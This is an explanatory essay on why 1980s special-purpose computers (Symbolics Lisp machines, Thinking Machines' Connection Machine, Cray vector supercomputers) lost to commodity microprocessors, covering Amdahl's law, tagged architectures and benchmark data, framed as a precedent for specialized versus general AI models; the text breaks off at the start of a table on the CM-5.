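# Specialized computers overtaken by commodity microprocessors, and what the precedent says about AI

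## What is a special-purpose computer, and what was it competing against?

A special-purpose computer is a machine with hardware designed for one kind of work, even if it can in principle run any program. In the 1980s several companies sold such machines at high prices. Some built workstations for Lisp, then the main programming language of artificial intelligence research. Thinking Machines, a company in Massachusetts, built the Connection Machine, which used up to 65,536 tiny processors to work on one problem. Others built vector supercomputers, which processed long rows of numbers for weapons laboratories, oil companies and weather forecasters. By the late 1990s most of the American makers had gone bankrupt, closed or been bought, and machines built from commodity microprocessors were doing most of the work. These are general-purpose, single-chip processors made in large numbers and sold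 to many kinds of customer.

A similar contest may now be under way in AI between models built for one domain and models trained broadly and used for nearly everything. Whether the specialized models will also lose depends on why special-purpose computers lost, and explaining that requires a few ideas about chips, programs and costs.

### A matter of degree

ENIAC, the American electronic computer of 1946, could in theory compute anything. In practice it mostly computed artillery tables, and its operators had to rewire it by hand for even a slightly different calculation (Thompson and Spanuth, 2018, *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*). John von Neumann's 1945 design, which drew on work by ENIAC's builders, removed the need for rewiring by storing the instructions in the machine's memory. Nearly every computer since then has also been able, in theory, to compute anything,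 but computers differ in which programs they run fast.

Lisp machines could also run programs in other languages. Symbolics, the best-known maker, advertised the full FORTRAN 77 language and standard Pascal in its sales literature (1985), and listed financial analysis and film animation among the uses. But the processor set aside four bits of each 36-bit word to record what type of data the other 32 held, and its circuits checked those bits as they computed. This design, called a tagged architecture, helps a great deal in Lisp, where the type of a value may not be settled until the program runs, but does little for FORTRAN, whose compiler knows the types beforehand.

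The Cray-1, the machine that made vector computing a business, is an even less clear-cut case. Cray Research's *An Introduction to the CRAY-1 Computer* (1975) described it as "a powerful general purpose computer". This was advertising, but it was fair. Strohmaier, Dongarra and colleagues note in *The marketplace of high-performance computing* (1999) that the Cray-1 was also the fastest machine of its day on scalar code, meaning programs that handle one data item at a time. But its advantage of more than ten times over conventional computers came from its vector hardware, so customers who had no long rows of numbers to process were paying for circuits they could not use. A machine's performance lead is this multiple, measured at a given date on the kind of work the machine was built for.

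### Intel and the calculator

The competing technology, the microprocessor, began as a cheaper way to build a desk calculator. In April 1969 Intel, which had been operating for less than a year and planned to make its money from memory chips, agreed to develop a chip set for the Japanese maker of Busicom calculators. In Thompson and Spanuth's account, Busicom wanted a dedicated chip and Intel built a universal one instead. But Faggin, Hoff and the chip's two other designers recall in *History of 4004* that Busicom's plan, which called for seven chips, was already partly programmable. It stored routines in read-only memory so that the same chips could be used in calculators, billing machines and cash registers.

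Intel had assigned Marcian Hoff only to act as liaison with the visiting engineers, but he thought their plan would cost too much. The logic was more complicated than that of the general-purpose computers he had used. The many connections between chips required large, expensive packages, and Intel had few people who could design chips. Hoff proposed moving the complexity from the circuits into the program. A small general-purpose processor would fetch sequences of simple instructions from memory to do what Busicom's engineers had meant to do in wiring.

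A general processor was slower than dedicated circuits, but speed hardly mattered in a calculator. Hoff and his colleague Stanley Mazor estimated that adding each decimal digit would take 80 microseconds, about the pace of an IBM computer Hoff had used in the early 1960s. When the Busicom engineers objected that they needed compact, calculator-specific commands, Mazor wrote a 20-byte program that interpreted such commands on the general processor. Busicom's managers chose the Intel design in October 1969.

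Federico Faggin joined Intel the following April to turn the design into a working chip, with help from Busicom's Masatoshi Shima. The first wafers of the processor, the 4004, came back at the end of 1970, but none of the chips worked because the factory had left out a processing step. The next batch worked. The finished chip had about 2,300 transistors and ran roughly 100,000 instructions a second. It was a microprocessor, a single chip containing the part of a computer that fetches instructions and carries them out.

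Intel's contract gave Busicom exclusive rights to the 4004, and many at Intel believed the chip was good for calculators and not much else. Faggin argued otherwise by using a 4004 to control the machine that tested 4004s. When Busicom ran into financial trouble and needed lower prices, Intel gave it a discount in exchange for the right to sell the chip for uses other than desktop calculators, and announced the chip in November 1971. The designers expected customers to put it inside control devices, not to use it in place of large computers. Hoff and Mazor worried that buyers used to minicomputers, which were the size of refrigerators, would find it too weak.

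### Fixed cost and per-unit cost

Three draftsmen drew the layout of the 4004 in coloured pencil at 500 times its real size. Workers then cut a master for each of the six layers that the factory would print onto the silicon. Even a simple chip took at least six months to go from logic design to working samples. All this design and preparation for manufacture is a fixed cost, which the maker pays once no matter how many chips it sells. The per-unit cost is the silicon, packaging and testing for each additional chip.

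The cost of making each chip has fallen, while the fixed costs of chipmaking have risen. Faggin and colleagues estimated that by 1996 a modern factory could have produced the functions of the whole Busicom chip set for about half a cent. Thompson and Spanuth put the cost of a new chip factory at $7 billion, with about as much again needed to design a new generation of chips and get it into production. Companies that made special-purpose computers had far fewer sales over which to spread fixed costs. Cray Research sold 65 Cray-1s in all, and Symbolics had installed some 1,500 systems by the autumn of 1985. By the mid-1990s, makers of microprocessors for personal computers were selling tens of millions a year.

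### Instruction sets, compilers and RISC

A processor's instruction set is the list of operations its circuits can carry out directly, such as adding two numbers or jumping to another point in the program. Programmers usually write in a language like Lisp or FORTRAN instead, and a program called a compiler translates their code into these instructions.

Designers can tailor a computer's instruction set to its specialty. *Symbolics, Inc*, a study of the company by Graylin, Kjolaas and colleagues, reproduces an example in which a short Lisp function for computing factorials was compiled for two machines. On the CADR, a Lisp machine that researchers built at MIT, the function took 10 instructions and 160 bits of memory. On the PDP-10, a general-purpose computer that many users shared, it took 16 instructions and 576 bits.

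A good compiler can also hide the specialized hardware from the user. *The CRAY-1 computer system* describes how the Cray-1's FORTRAN compiler found the innermost loops in an ordinary program and turned them into vector instructions, so scientists didn't have to change their code. This made the machine easier to sell, but it also kept their programs in a standard language that compilers for other machines could translate.

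In the 1980s microprocessor designers began to rely much more on the compiler. RISC, short for reduced instruction set computer, is a design style in which the processor has only simple instructions, the circuits execute them very fast (ideally one per clock tick), and the compiler builds complicated operations from them. Hoff's calculator relied on a similar trade-off. Strohmaier and colleagues credit RISC, together with the low cost of large-scale production, for the jump in microprocessor performance that threatened supercomputers around 1990. They also point out that the Cray-1 had already followed one of RISC's rules, that arithmetic should work only on values already loaded into the processor's registers. Good design ideas from special-purpose machines could be used in microprocessors too.

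### Moore's law and Dennard scaling

Gordon Moore, one of Intel's founders, observed in 1965 that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he revised the pace to every two years. Moore's law strictly describes transistor counts, but in the popular version, which Thompson and Spanuth quote, hardware performance doubles every two years at constant cost, a 32-fold increase in a decade. Supercomputers improved faster. Strohmaier and colleagues found that the peak speed of the fastest machines had risen about a hundredfold per decade for five decades, doubling about every eighteen months.

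Chips got faster as they gained transistors because the transistors were also shrinking. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM described this relationship, now called Dennard scaling, in 1974. If a transistor's dimensions and voltage are reduced by a factor k, it switches k times faster, takes up 1/k² of the area and draws 1/k² of the power. Power per square millimetre therefore stays the same. For about thirty years, each generation of chips could hold more transistors and run them at a higher clock speed without overheating, so existing programs ran faster without any work from their programmers.

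Clock speeds levelled off in the mid-2000s because voltages could fall no further without transistors leaking too much current. Using US government price data, Thompson and Spanuth estimate that chips' speed per dollar improved by 48% a year from 2000 to 2004, but by less than 10% a year from 2008. Any lesson drawn from the 1980s and 1990s has to take into account that the physics was then unusually favourable to general-purpose chips.

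### Amdahl's law

A performance lead applies only to the work that the special hardware can do, and real jobs contain other work as well. Amdahl (1967), then an engineer at IBM, made the point in a short paper against the fashion for machines with many processors. The paper has no equation in it, but the argument is easy to write as one. Suppose a job takes an hour, and a fraction p of that time goes on work that a new machine does s times faster. The job now takes (1 − p) + p/s hours, so

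speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Let p be 90% and s be 20. The hour shrinks to 0.1 + 0.045 = 0.145 hours, so the whole job runs about 6.9 times faster. More than two thirds of the remaining time is spent on the tenth of the job that the special hardware doesn't speed up. Even an infinitely fast special unit would make the whole job only 10 times faster.

The speedup is even smaller when the machine is slow at everything else. If the ordinary tenth of the job runs at half speed, the whole job takes 0.245 hours, a speedup of about 4.1. This is why the Cray-1's speed on scalar code mattered so much.

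Amdahl's own figures were more pessimistic. He reported that about 40% of the instructions in production runs were "housekeeping", the work of moving and organizing data, and that this share had barely changed in ten years. A special-purpose machine might halve it. He thought this work had to be done one step at a time, so he estimated that parallel hardware could speed up computation by at most five to seven times. He also thought that probably only 65% of a typical program could run in parallel. By the formula, 32 arithmetic units working together would then make the program about 2.7 times as fast.

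Amdahl's law assumes that the size of the job stays fixed, but customers with a faster machine often run a bigger job. A forecaster who gets a computer ten times as fast may use a finer grid, and the extra grid points add mostly to the parallel part. Justin Rattner of Intel wrote in a note to a 2007 reprint of Amdahl's paper that the sequential share can become negligible for problems that grow with the machine. The fraction p therefore depends on the customer as well as the program. A laboratory running one enormous simulation could get nearly all of a special machine's performance lead, while an office with mixed work got much less.

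### The three families

Lisp machines began in 1974 as a project at the MIT Artificial Intelligence Laboratory to give each programmer a personal computer built for Lisp instead of a share of a larger machine. People from the laboratory founded Symbolics in 1980, and a year later the company was selling a repackaged version of the MIT design. The company eventually failed, and Symbolics (1996) told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that nothing would remain for its shareholders.

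Danny Hillis, a doctoral student at the same laboratory, conceived the Connection Machine. Its early models were data-parallel, meaning they applied the same operation to many data items at once, each on its own processor. The full first model cost $2.5 million, according to the Computer History Museum's *CM-1*, which calls it "useful only for certain problems". Thinking Machines, which built it, was founded in May 1983 according to *Final Report*, an MIT course study of the company, or in 1982 according to the museum. The company entered bankruptcy in August 1994 and later announced a plan to re-emerge as a software business (Thinking Machines Corporation, 1995).

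A single instruction on a vector processor can operate on a whole row of numbers. On the Cray-1, one instruction could add as many as 64 pairs, with a new pair entering the adder every 12.5 billionths of a second. Control Data Corporation had delivered a vector machine two years before the Cray-1 but built only four. Seymour Cray, who designed the Cray-1, later left Cray Research to found Cray Computer, which spent more than $200 million on a successor before filing for bankruptcy (Los Angeles Times, 1995).

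| Company | Kind of machine | Launch | End | Source of dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolics | Lisp machine | Founded 1980; first product 1981 | Bankruptcy petition January 1993; assets sold 1995 | Symbolics; Symbolics |
| Thinking Machines | Connection Machine | CM-1 announced April 1986; CM-2 April 1987; CM-5 November 1991 | Bankruptcy August 1994 | *Final Report*; Thinking Machines Corporation |
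| Cray Research | Vector | First Cray-1 delivered 1976 | Silicon Graphics bought the company in 1996 | Strohmaier and colleagues |
| ETA Systems (Control Data) | Vector | First ETA10 delivered 1987 | Closed April 1989 | Strohmaier and colleagues |
| Cray Computer | Vector | Founded 1989; one Cray-3 delivered 1992 | Bankruptcy March 1995 | Strohmaier and colleagues; Los Angeles Times |

Microprocessors did not cause all of these endings. Strohmaier and colleagues blame ETA's closure largely on its neglect of standard software, and Fujitsu, Hitachi and NEC were still building vector machines in Japan at the end of the 1990s. But in November 1998, for the first time, microprocessor-based machines held all top ten places in the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of the world's most powerful computers, and the highest-ranked vector machine was eighteenth.

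## What did Lisp machines build into hardware, and how did ordinary computers do without it?

Lisp was hard to run quickly on 1970s computers. A Lisp variable can hold a whole number at one moment and a list the next, so unless the programmer has declared the variable's type, the program has to check the type of its value as it runs.

Lisp programs also use memory in a way that is hard to plan for. The basic unit of data is the cons cell, a pair of pointers, one to an item and the other to the next cell in the list. A program may create hundreds of thousands of these cells, and the programmer writes no instructions for releasing them. The Lisp system has to find the cells that nothing points to anymore and free their space. This process, called garbage collection, usually caused noticeable pauses.

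On the PDP-10, a cons cell fitted into one 36-bit word of memory, which held exactly two 18-bit pointers. But 18 bits can distinguish only 2¹⁸, or 262,144, addresses, so a Lisp program and all its data had to fit into that many words, a little over a megabyte. Graylin and colleagues report that Tom Knight, whose 1979 MIT thesis describes the CADR, pointed out that going beyond this limit would take two words per cell and drastic changes to the Lisp system. Knight also wanted programming tools that reacted to each change in a program, for example by listing the other procedures it might affect. A PDP-10 could do this for one user, but not for everyone sharing it.

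The PDP-10 also had no spare bits to record types. Gabriel's *Performance and Evaluation of Lisp Systems* (1985) describes how MacLisp, the main Lisp for that machine, managed without them. Each page of about a thousand words held objects of only one type, so the program could find a value's type by looking up its page in a table. This made numbers awkward to handle, because each one needed a place in memory on a page of the right type. To reduce the problem, MacLisp kept the whole numbers from about −1000 to 1000 permanently in memory and used separate stacks for numbers in the middle of a calculation. With these techniques and some declarations from the programmer, it became the standard against which people measured all other Lisps.

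### Checking types and adding at the same time

After its repackaged CADR, Symbolics sold the 3600, a completely new design based on research from 1979 to 1982. A word holding a number had 32 bits for the number, two for its type and two for a method of storing lists. A word holding a pointer had 28 bits for the address and six for the type. These addresses could reach 1,024 times as many words as the PDP-10's.

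When the 3600 executed an Add instruction, its circuits began adding the two operands and checking their types at the same time. If both were whole numbers of ordinary size, the sum was ready and the check had added no time. If one was a floating-point number (a number with a decimal part), the processor switched to a built-in routine for that type. For whole numbers too big for one word, it switched to a routine written in Lisp. The same instruction worked for every kind of number, so programmers gained nothing by declaring number types.

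The two list bits saved memory. In the ordinary layout, the list (3 2 1) takes six words, because each of its three cells needs a pointer to its item and a pointer to the next cell. On the 3600, the two bits could indicate that the next item was in the next word of memory, so the list didn't need the second pointers and took only three words. The CADR used the same method.

### Microcode and the factorial example

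The CADR relied less on special circuits and more on microcode. A microcoded processor carries out each instruction by running a short routine of simpler steps, which it keeps in its own fast memory. On the CADR, this memory was writable and held up to about 16,000 steps, so MIT's programmers could add single instructions for common Lisp operations. Lisp Machines Inc. (LMI), the MIT laboratory's other spin-off, went further with its Lambda computer, which could translate a user's own functions into microcode. On a theorem-proving benchmark in Gabriel's book, this cut the Lambda's time from 31.7 seconds to 10.6.

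The factorial example in Knight's thesis shows how an instruction set designed for Lisp saved memory. The CADR needed 10 instructions of 16 bits each and the PDP-10 needed 16 instructions of 36 bits each, so the PDP-10 program was 3.6 times as large. Most of the saving came from the CADR's shorter instructions. They could usually take their operands from a stack of temporary values without specifying an address, while every PDP-10 instruction had room for a full 18-bit address, even if it didn't use one.

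The example measures size, which mattered when a machine with a couple of megabytes of memory cost around a million dollars, but it doesn't measure speed. On TAK, a small benchmark consisting mostly of function calls, Gabriel lists 2.90 seconds for the LM-2, Symbolics' repackaged CADR, and 0.48 seconds for a large PDP-10.

The 3600 was much faster than the LM-2 because Symbolics moved more of the work from microcode into circuits. The 3600 kept the top of the stack in two fast memories of about a thousand words each, so adding or removing an item took a single machine cycle. This sped up function calls, which Lisp programs make constantly. Gabriel notes that the compiler produced less optimized code than it might have, partly because the hardware handled problems that compilers usually solve.

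### Hardware help for garbage collection

A simple garbage collector searches all of a program's data, which is slow when much of that data is on disk. David Moon, an engineer at Symbolics, wrote a collector that concentrated on recently created objects, because most of them fall out of use quickly. But an old object may point to a new one, which the collector must then keep. On the 3600, special circuits detected such pointers as the processor wrote them to memory and recorded which pages contained them, so the collector could search only those pages. Type tags also helped by distinguishing pointers from numbers with the same bits.

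Russell Noftsker, the chief executive of Symbolics, said that programs ran faster with this collector than with no garbage collection. He had a product to sell, but his claim has a plausible explanation. Symbolics advertised that the collector reduced paging, the slow transfer of data between memory and disk. A program that never reclaims memory spreads its data over more and more pages, so it has to use the disk more often.

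### Gabriel's benchmarks

Richard Gabriel studied Lisp performance at Stanford from February 1981 to October 1984. He gathered about twenty test programs, which many builders of Lisp systems ran on their own machines. His book gives the times and, for many of the programs, counts of the operations they perform. TAK calls itself about 63,600 times and otherwise only subtracts 1 and compares numbers. Boyer, the theorem-proving benchmark, mostly manipulates lists and creates about 226,000 cons cells. Frpoly raises polynomials to a power. The table gives times in seconds for a 3600 with an optional unit that fetched instructions early, and for four general-purpose computers.

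| Computer and Lisp system | TAK | Boyer, without garbage collection | Boyer, with garbage collection | Frpoly, 15th power, without garbage collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolics 3600 | 0.43 | 9.40 | 11.17 | 2.65 |
| PDP-10 (MacLisp) | 0.48 | 6.47 | 18.07 | 3.15 |
| VAX 8600 (DEC's Common Lisp) | 0.45 | 12.18 | 26.47 | 4.13 |
| VAX-11/780 (DEC's Common Lisp) | 1.83 | 46.79 | 87.69 | 13.21 |
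| Sun workstation (Portable Standard Lisp) | 1.44 | 31.26 | 46.25 | 86.10 |

On the Boyer benchmark, the 3600 was no faster than the big PDP-10 when garbage collection was excluded, but it was 1.6 times as fast when garbage collection was included. Garbage collection took 16% of the 3600's total time and 64% of the PDP-10's. These shares depend partly on how much memory each machine had, since a system with more free space collects less often. But they fit the view that the 3600's advantage was greater in long programs that used a lot of memory than in small tests. The 3600 also had only one user at a time, while many people normally shared a large PDP-10.

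The Sun is the more important comparison because it used a commodity microprocessor from Motorola's 68000 family. The 3600 was about 3.3 times as fast as the Sun on TAK and on Boyer, 4.1 times as fast on Boyer with garbage collection, and 32 times as fast on Frpoly.

Software accounts for much of that last figure. The Lisp system used on the Sun took 35.46 seconds to run Frpoly on a VAX-11/780, while DEC's took 13.21 seconds on the same model. Excluding debugging settings, TAK times on that VAX ranged from 0.83 seconds to more than 3 across different Lisp systems. This range is wider than the 3600's lead over the Sun on the same program.

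Lisp systems were also improving quickly. During his study, Gabriel saw some become up to four times as fast on particular benchmarks and two or three times as fast overall. He attributed this partly to the benchmarks, because people who saw a poor result often improved their systems. There was still room for improvement, since a version of TAK written by hand in PDP-10 machine instructions took 0.255 seconds, about half of MacLisp's time.

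### Tags without extra bits

Programmers found a way to tag values without widening the computer's words. If the Lisp system places every object at an address divisible by eight, the last three bits of each address are always zero, so the system can use those bits of the pointer for a type code. Whole numbers can carry a code too, if the system shifts them left to make room.

Arithmetic on such numbers needs little extra work. Watt (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, gives the rule. Suppose the system stores a number n as 2ˢn + t, where s is the number of bits it shifts by and t is the tag. Then

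code(a + b) = code(a) + code(b) − t

If the tag for whole numbers is zero, an ordinary add instruction gives the correct result. With a two-bit shift, the system stores 5 as 20 and 7 as 28. Adding 20 and 28 gives 48, the code for 12. The program still has to check that both operands are whole numbers and that the result isn't too large, which takes a few more instructions.

Lucid, a company that sold Lisp for ordinary computers, did some type checks without extra instructions. *Unaligned Data Trapping* (Zubkoff, 1990) explains that Lucid's system used three tag bits and relied on the fact that many processors cannot load a word from an address that isn't on a word boundary. If pointers to lists carry the tag 1, the compiler can follow one with a single instruction that subtracts 1 from the pointer and loads from the resulting address, which is on a word boundary. If the value is instead a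 whole number with the tag 0, subtracting 1 produces an odd address, so the processor stops the load and jumps to an error routine, which is called a trap.

Some makers of general-purpose chips added a little hardware for Lisp and similar languages. Sun's SPARC processor had an add instruction that could trap if either operand had a 1 in its last two bits. This let it check that both operands were whole numbers while adding them, as the 3600 did. In a newsgroup discussion, *Re: interrupting for overflow and loop termination* (2005), John Mashey, who had worked on the MIPS family of RISC chips, recalled the search for useful features of this kind. He said the best general idea was to let programs handle their own traps with little overhead.

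### What checking cost on a plain RISC chip

Steenkiste and Hennessy, in *LISP on a Reduced-Instruction-Set-Processor* (1986), measured how much time a processor lost without tag hardware. They adapted Portable Standard Lisp, the system used on Gabriel's Sun, to MIPS-X, a RISC processor. Stanford was still building the chip, so they ran eleven programs on a simulator, including part of a Lisp compiler, a simple inventory system and Boyer. Every MIPS-X instruction took one cycle, so counting instructions and idle cycles gave accurate times.

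Checking tags took 11.4% of the time on average, and adding and removing them brought the total to about 22%. Function calls and returns took nearly 25%. By Amdahl's law, hardware that eliminated all the time spent on tags would have sped up these programs by a factor of 1/(1 − 0.22), or about 1.3.

This underestimates the value of tag hardware, because Portable Standard Lisp saved time by not checking types in list operations. Steenkiste and Hennessy found that adding those checks would make the programs run 14.6% longer. A program that took 100 units of time without the checks would take 114.6 with them, and hardware that handled tags in no time would reduce that to 78, a speedup of about 1.5. If general-purpose chips double in speed every two years, they become 1.5 times as fast in about fourteen months.

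Type checks could slow arithmetic far more. Adding two numbers already in the processor took one cycle without checks and 59 with them, because the Lisp system called a general routine that could handle any type. TAK ran 6.3 times as fast with unchecked arithmetic. This slow routine probably accounted for much of the 3600's 32-fold lead over the Sun on Frpoly. Steenkiste and Hennessy suggested starting with a quick test for ordinary whole numbers, by far the most common case, and calling the general routine only when that test fails.

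Programmers could also turn the checks off, but then a number that grew too large might produce a wrong answer without warning, and such errors were hard to find. Symbolics' customers got both speed and safety, an advantage that a benchmark misses if it compares a checked program on a Lisp machine with an unchecked one elsewhere. Later measurements by the same two researchers suggested that a minimal amount of tag hardware, rather than a whole Lisp machine, was enough to get most of the benefit, and that tag operations could be fairly fast even with no tag hardware.

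A processor with a faster clock could outperform one with circuits better suited to Lisp. The Symbolics 3600 took five or six cycles of 180 to 250 nanoseconds to find the rest of a list, or roughly 900 to 1,500 nanoseconds including the type check. MIPS-X needed two or three cycles at a planned 50 nanoseconds each, or 100 to 150 nanoseconds without a check. Ten more cycles for checking would have raised that to 600 to 650 nanoseconds, still faster than the 3600.

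The same software methods have outlasted tagged hardware and are now in everyday use, since languages such as JavaScript and Python also keep track of types while a program runs. Watt tested several ways of storing the tags on current processors and found that a few operations on bits already in the processor are often faster than a single read of the type from memory.

### Prices, sales and closures

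The first commercial Lisp machines cost as much as $150,000. They met a real need, because in the early 1980s nobody considered workstations like Sun's a serious alternative for Lisp development. By the middle of the decade, those workstations were good enough for many customers. In 1988 a Symbolics 3600-series system still cost between $36,000 and $125,000, according to Graylin and colleagues, while a Sun that could run Lisp well enough for development started at $14,000. The Sun could also run other software its buyer needed.

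Makers of Lisp machines responded by putting their designs on a single chip. A May 1988 article by Glenn Zorpette in an IEEE newspaper, which Horton (1988) reprinted in *Re: Symbolics stock*, describes the first results. Texas Instruments, the second-largest maker, had designed a Lisp microprocessor and put it on a board for Apple's Macintosh II. The special-purpose computer had become an accelerator, a processor added to a general-purpose machine to speed up certain work. A complete system cost $15,000 to $25,000, and Macintosh II owners could upgrade for $10,000.

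The new microExplorer was about two and a half times as fast as the $40,000 Lisp machine that Texas Instruments had introduced in 1984. Speed per dollar had therefore risen four- to sevenfold in four years, equivalent to at least a doubling every two years. The microExplorer also ran Lisp faster than general-purpose workstations at a similar price, so Lisp hardware could still be the better buy for running Lisp.

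But fewer customers needed that much speed. Neil Weste of Symbolics, which was preparing its own Lisp chip, told Zorpette that many users now wanted Unix or MS-DOS and that for them "lower performance is OK." Symbolics' product sales fell from $101.6 million in its 1986 financial year to $82.1 million in 1987 and $55.6 million in 1988. Its income from services rose from $12.6 million to $25.5 million over the same period, which did not make up for the drop. In 1988 there were about 7,000 Lisp machines in the world, and the industry analyst Harvey Newquist thought they might already outnumber experienced Lisp programmers.

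By 1991 LMI, Xerox and Texas Instruments had all left the market for Lisp workstations, and Symbolics was about a sixth of its former size. The machines' remaining defenders argued that even companies selling Lisp for RISC computers admitted that Lisp machines could match or beat the newest RISC systems, especially on large applications, despite using older chip technology. Gabriel's results make this believable, since the Symbolics 3600's lead over the Sun was larger when garbage collection time was included, and larger still on the Frpoly benchmark, where the Sun's Lisp probably had to use its slow checked arithmetic. But the results predate fast RISC workstations, so they can't confirm the claim. The defenders also conceded that the ideal machine for a problem was not always the most economical one.

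Accounts of Symbolics' bankruptcy give different dates, but the company's own regulatory filing settles the matter in favour of January 1993.

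## Why did the Connection Machine give up its custom processors?

Lisp machines still worked through a program one value at a time, and Danny Hillis believed that artificial intelligence needed a different kind of computer. In the late 1970s even the fastest supercomputers could not recognize a face or use language as well as a five-year-old, although a brain's parts are much slower than a computer's. Hillis first described his alternative in a 1981 MIT memo, according to Thelen's *Connection Machine*.

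In an ordinary computer, one processor fetches data from a large memory a few words at a time, and the rest of the memory sits idle. Hillis proposed to split the memory into thousands of small pieces, put a very simple processor beside each one, and connect the processors in a network so that any of them could reach any other. The idea went back to Scott Fahlman's NETL, a design for storing knowledge as a graph in which points stand for concepts, such as "canary" or "bird", and links stand for relations between them. NETL gave every point and link its own small computing element, so a machine could in principle follow thousands of links at once.

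### 65,536 one-bit processors

Thinking Machines put 16 processors on each chip of the CM-1, its first model, and 4,096 of these chips in a full machine, according to the Computer History Museum's *The Connection Machine*. Each processor had 4,096 bits of memory, enough for about 500 characters of text, and handled one bit at a time. It added two 32-bit numbers bit by bit, starting with the lowest and carrying as needed. Hillis reasoned that wider circuits would be wasteful because AI programs mostly work on small items of data.

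The chips formed a 12-dimensional hypercube. If each chip is numbered with 12 binary digits, a wire connects any two chips whose numbers differ in exactly one digit, so every chip has 12 neighbours. Each hop changes one digit to match the destination's number, so a message can reach any of the 4,096 chips in at most 12 hops. The hypercube needs 24,576 connections, while wiring every pair of chips directly would have taken more than eight million.

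The full machine got all its speed from the number of its processors. Together they could carry out about a billion instructions a second, but each carried out only about 15,000. Intel's 4004 managed more than that in 1971, though the two processors' instructions did different amounts of work.

A conventional host computer, such as a Lisp machine, ran the program and sent each instruction to all the processors at once. Each processor executed or skipped the instruction, depending on the data it held. This design, called SIMD (single instruction, multiple data), saves circuitry because the processors don't each need their own hardware to fetch and decode instructions.

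### Adding up a list in three steps

Data-parallel programming often requires a new method for a familiar job. Suppose a program needs the running totals of a list: the first number, the sum of the first two, the sum of the first three, and so on. An ordinary loop computes each total from the one before it, but in 1986 Hillis and his colleague Guy Steele described a way to compute the totals in parallel. Georgia Tech (2024) still teaches their method.

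Each processor starts with one number. In the first step, every processor adds the value from the processor one place to its left. In the second step it adds the value from two places to its left, and in the third step from four places. A processor with no other processor that far to its left keeps its value.

| | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 | P5 | P6 | P7 | P8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
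| After adding from 1 place away | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 13 | 15 |
| After adding from 2 places away | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 | 14 | 18 | 22 | 26 |
| After adding from 4 places away | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 | 15 | 21 | 28 | 36 |

The last processor now holds the sum of the whole list, and the others hold the running totals. Because the distance doubles each time, a list of n numbers takes log₂ n steps. A list of 65,536 numbers takes 16 steps, while a loop would need 65,535 additions in a row.

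That is a 4,096-fold reduction in steps from 65,536 processors. The reduction is smaller than the number of processors because the parallel method performs about 15 times as many additions in total as the loop. The extra work is acceptable when so many processors are available. But a single conventional processor was also much faster than any one of the Connection Machine's, so the real gain was smaller still.

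Many programs use running totals for purposes other than addition. If each processor holding a wanted record starts with 1 and the others start with 0, the running total at each wanted record gives its position in a new, shorter list. Steele counted the method among the most important building blocks of data-parallel programs.

### Branches and idle processors

Programs that treat different data differently wasted processor time. Suppose half the processors hold records that need a 10-instruction routine, and the other half hold records that need a different routine of 30. The host has to send out the two routines one after the other, so the job takes 40 instruction times. Half the processors work for 10 of those and half for 30, so on average a processor is idle half the time. Processors with their own instruction streams would all finish within 30 instruction times.

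The share of idle processors grows with the number of cases. If ten routines of equal length each handle a tenth of the records, 90% of the processors are idle at any moment.

Hillis thought AI problems had regular patterns of control and would therefore suit a single instruction stream. Work with many special cases did not suit one, and a single stream also meant that the machine ran one large job at a time. This made it of little use to a laboratory with a hundred users and a hundred small programs.

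### What the CM-1 lacked

The CM-1 disappointed even the AI researchers it was meant for. *Final Report*, the MIT course study, says its small memories forced programmers to cut their data into tiny portions. Gerald Salton of Cornell University tried searching documents on the machine and reported "horrible" results. Files could enter and leave only through the host, so loading them was very slow.

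The machine also had no floating-point hardware and did not run FORTRAN, so most scientists wouldn't consider it. Gordon Bell, the engineer behind DEC's VAX computers, called it "a dog" for general scientific work. Craig Stanfill, who worked on AI at Thinking Machines, found that floating-point arithmetic was useful for AI too. It helped a program reason from stored examples by picking out those nearest to a new case. Hillis had designed the hardware around one theory of how AI programs would work, and some of the better methods turned out to need capabilities it lacked.

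By his own account, Hillis put flexibility ahead of speed because he wanted to test the architecture. That is a reasonable aim for a research prototype, but customers were paying millions for the machine. Thinking Machines sold seven of them. *The Rise and Fall of Thinking Machines* (Taubes, 1995) puts the price at $5 million, twice the Computer History Museum's figure.

### The CM-2's floating-point chips

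The company's first proposal for a successor, written soon after the CM-1 appeared, used off-the-shelf microprocessors. Hillis favoured 32-bit processors, but the engineer Brewster Kahle argued for keeping the one-bit design because it was fast, compact and simple. Kahle's side won, so the company put off its move to standard processors for about five years.

The CM-2 of 1987 kept the 65,536 one-bit processors, gave each at least 16 times as much memory, and added 2,048 floating-point chips made by Weitek, one for every 32 processors. The two were awkward to connect because a floating-point chip needs all the bits of one number at once. When 32 one-bit processors send their numbers out together, the first bits of all 32 numbers arrive, then the second bits, and so on. Thinking Machines designed and patented a circuit, the transposer, to collect and rearrange the bits.

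With these additions, a team from Mobil and Thinking Machines reached 6 gigaflops (billion floating-point operations per second) on a CM-2 in 1989 and won the Gordon Bell Prize, which Bell had set up to reward practical results in parallel computing. The largest Cray of the previous year had a peak speed of 2.8 gigaflops. In *Ultracomputers*, Bell (1992) had reservations about such comparisons because the prizewinning CM-2 programs of 1989 and 1990 used 32-bit numbers, which are less precise than the 64-bit numbers usual on a Cray, and solved modified problems 4 to 16 times larger than people would ordinarily have chosen. Even so, the CM-2 had a performance lead on large enough problems of the right kind.

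The Connection Machine's lead in speed per dollar did not last. The 1989 Bell Prize for price and performance went to a CM-2 program that ran at 400 megaflops (million operations a second) per million dollars. The 1990 prize went to a program that reached 800 on an Intel machine with 128 standard microprocessors. The two programs did different calculations, so the doubling is only a rough measure of how the machines compared.

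Meanwhile the custom one-bit processors had begun to slow down the floating-point chips that customers wanted. David Waltz, who ran the company's AI group, said that many early customers did most of their computing on the floating-point chips and ignored the one-bit processors. For the CM-200, an upgraded CM-2, programmers rewrote the system software almost from scratch to "get the bit processors out of the way", which made the machine three to five times as fast. This speedup is the clearest evidence against the original design, because it came from the company's own engineers and compared closely related machines.

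### The CM-5

In the autumn of 1991 Thinking Machines announced the CM-5, which used Sun's SPARC microprocessors instead of one-bit processors. Each node, or small computer within the machine, had one SPARC, four vector units for arithmetic and 32 megabytes of memory. Ordinary Sun servers ran the users' programs and managed groups of at least 32 nodes.

| Model | Processors in the largest version | Floating-point hardware | Instruction streams |
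|---|---|---|---|
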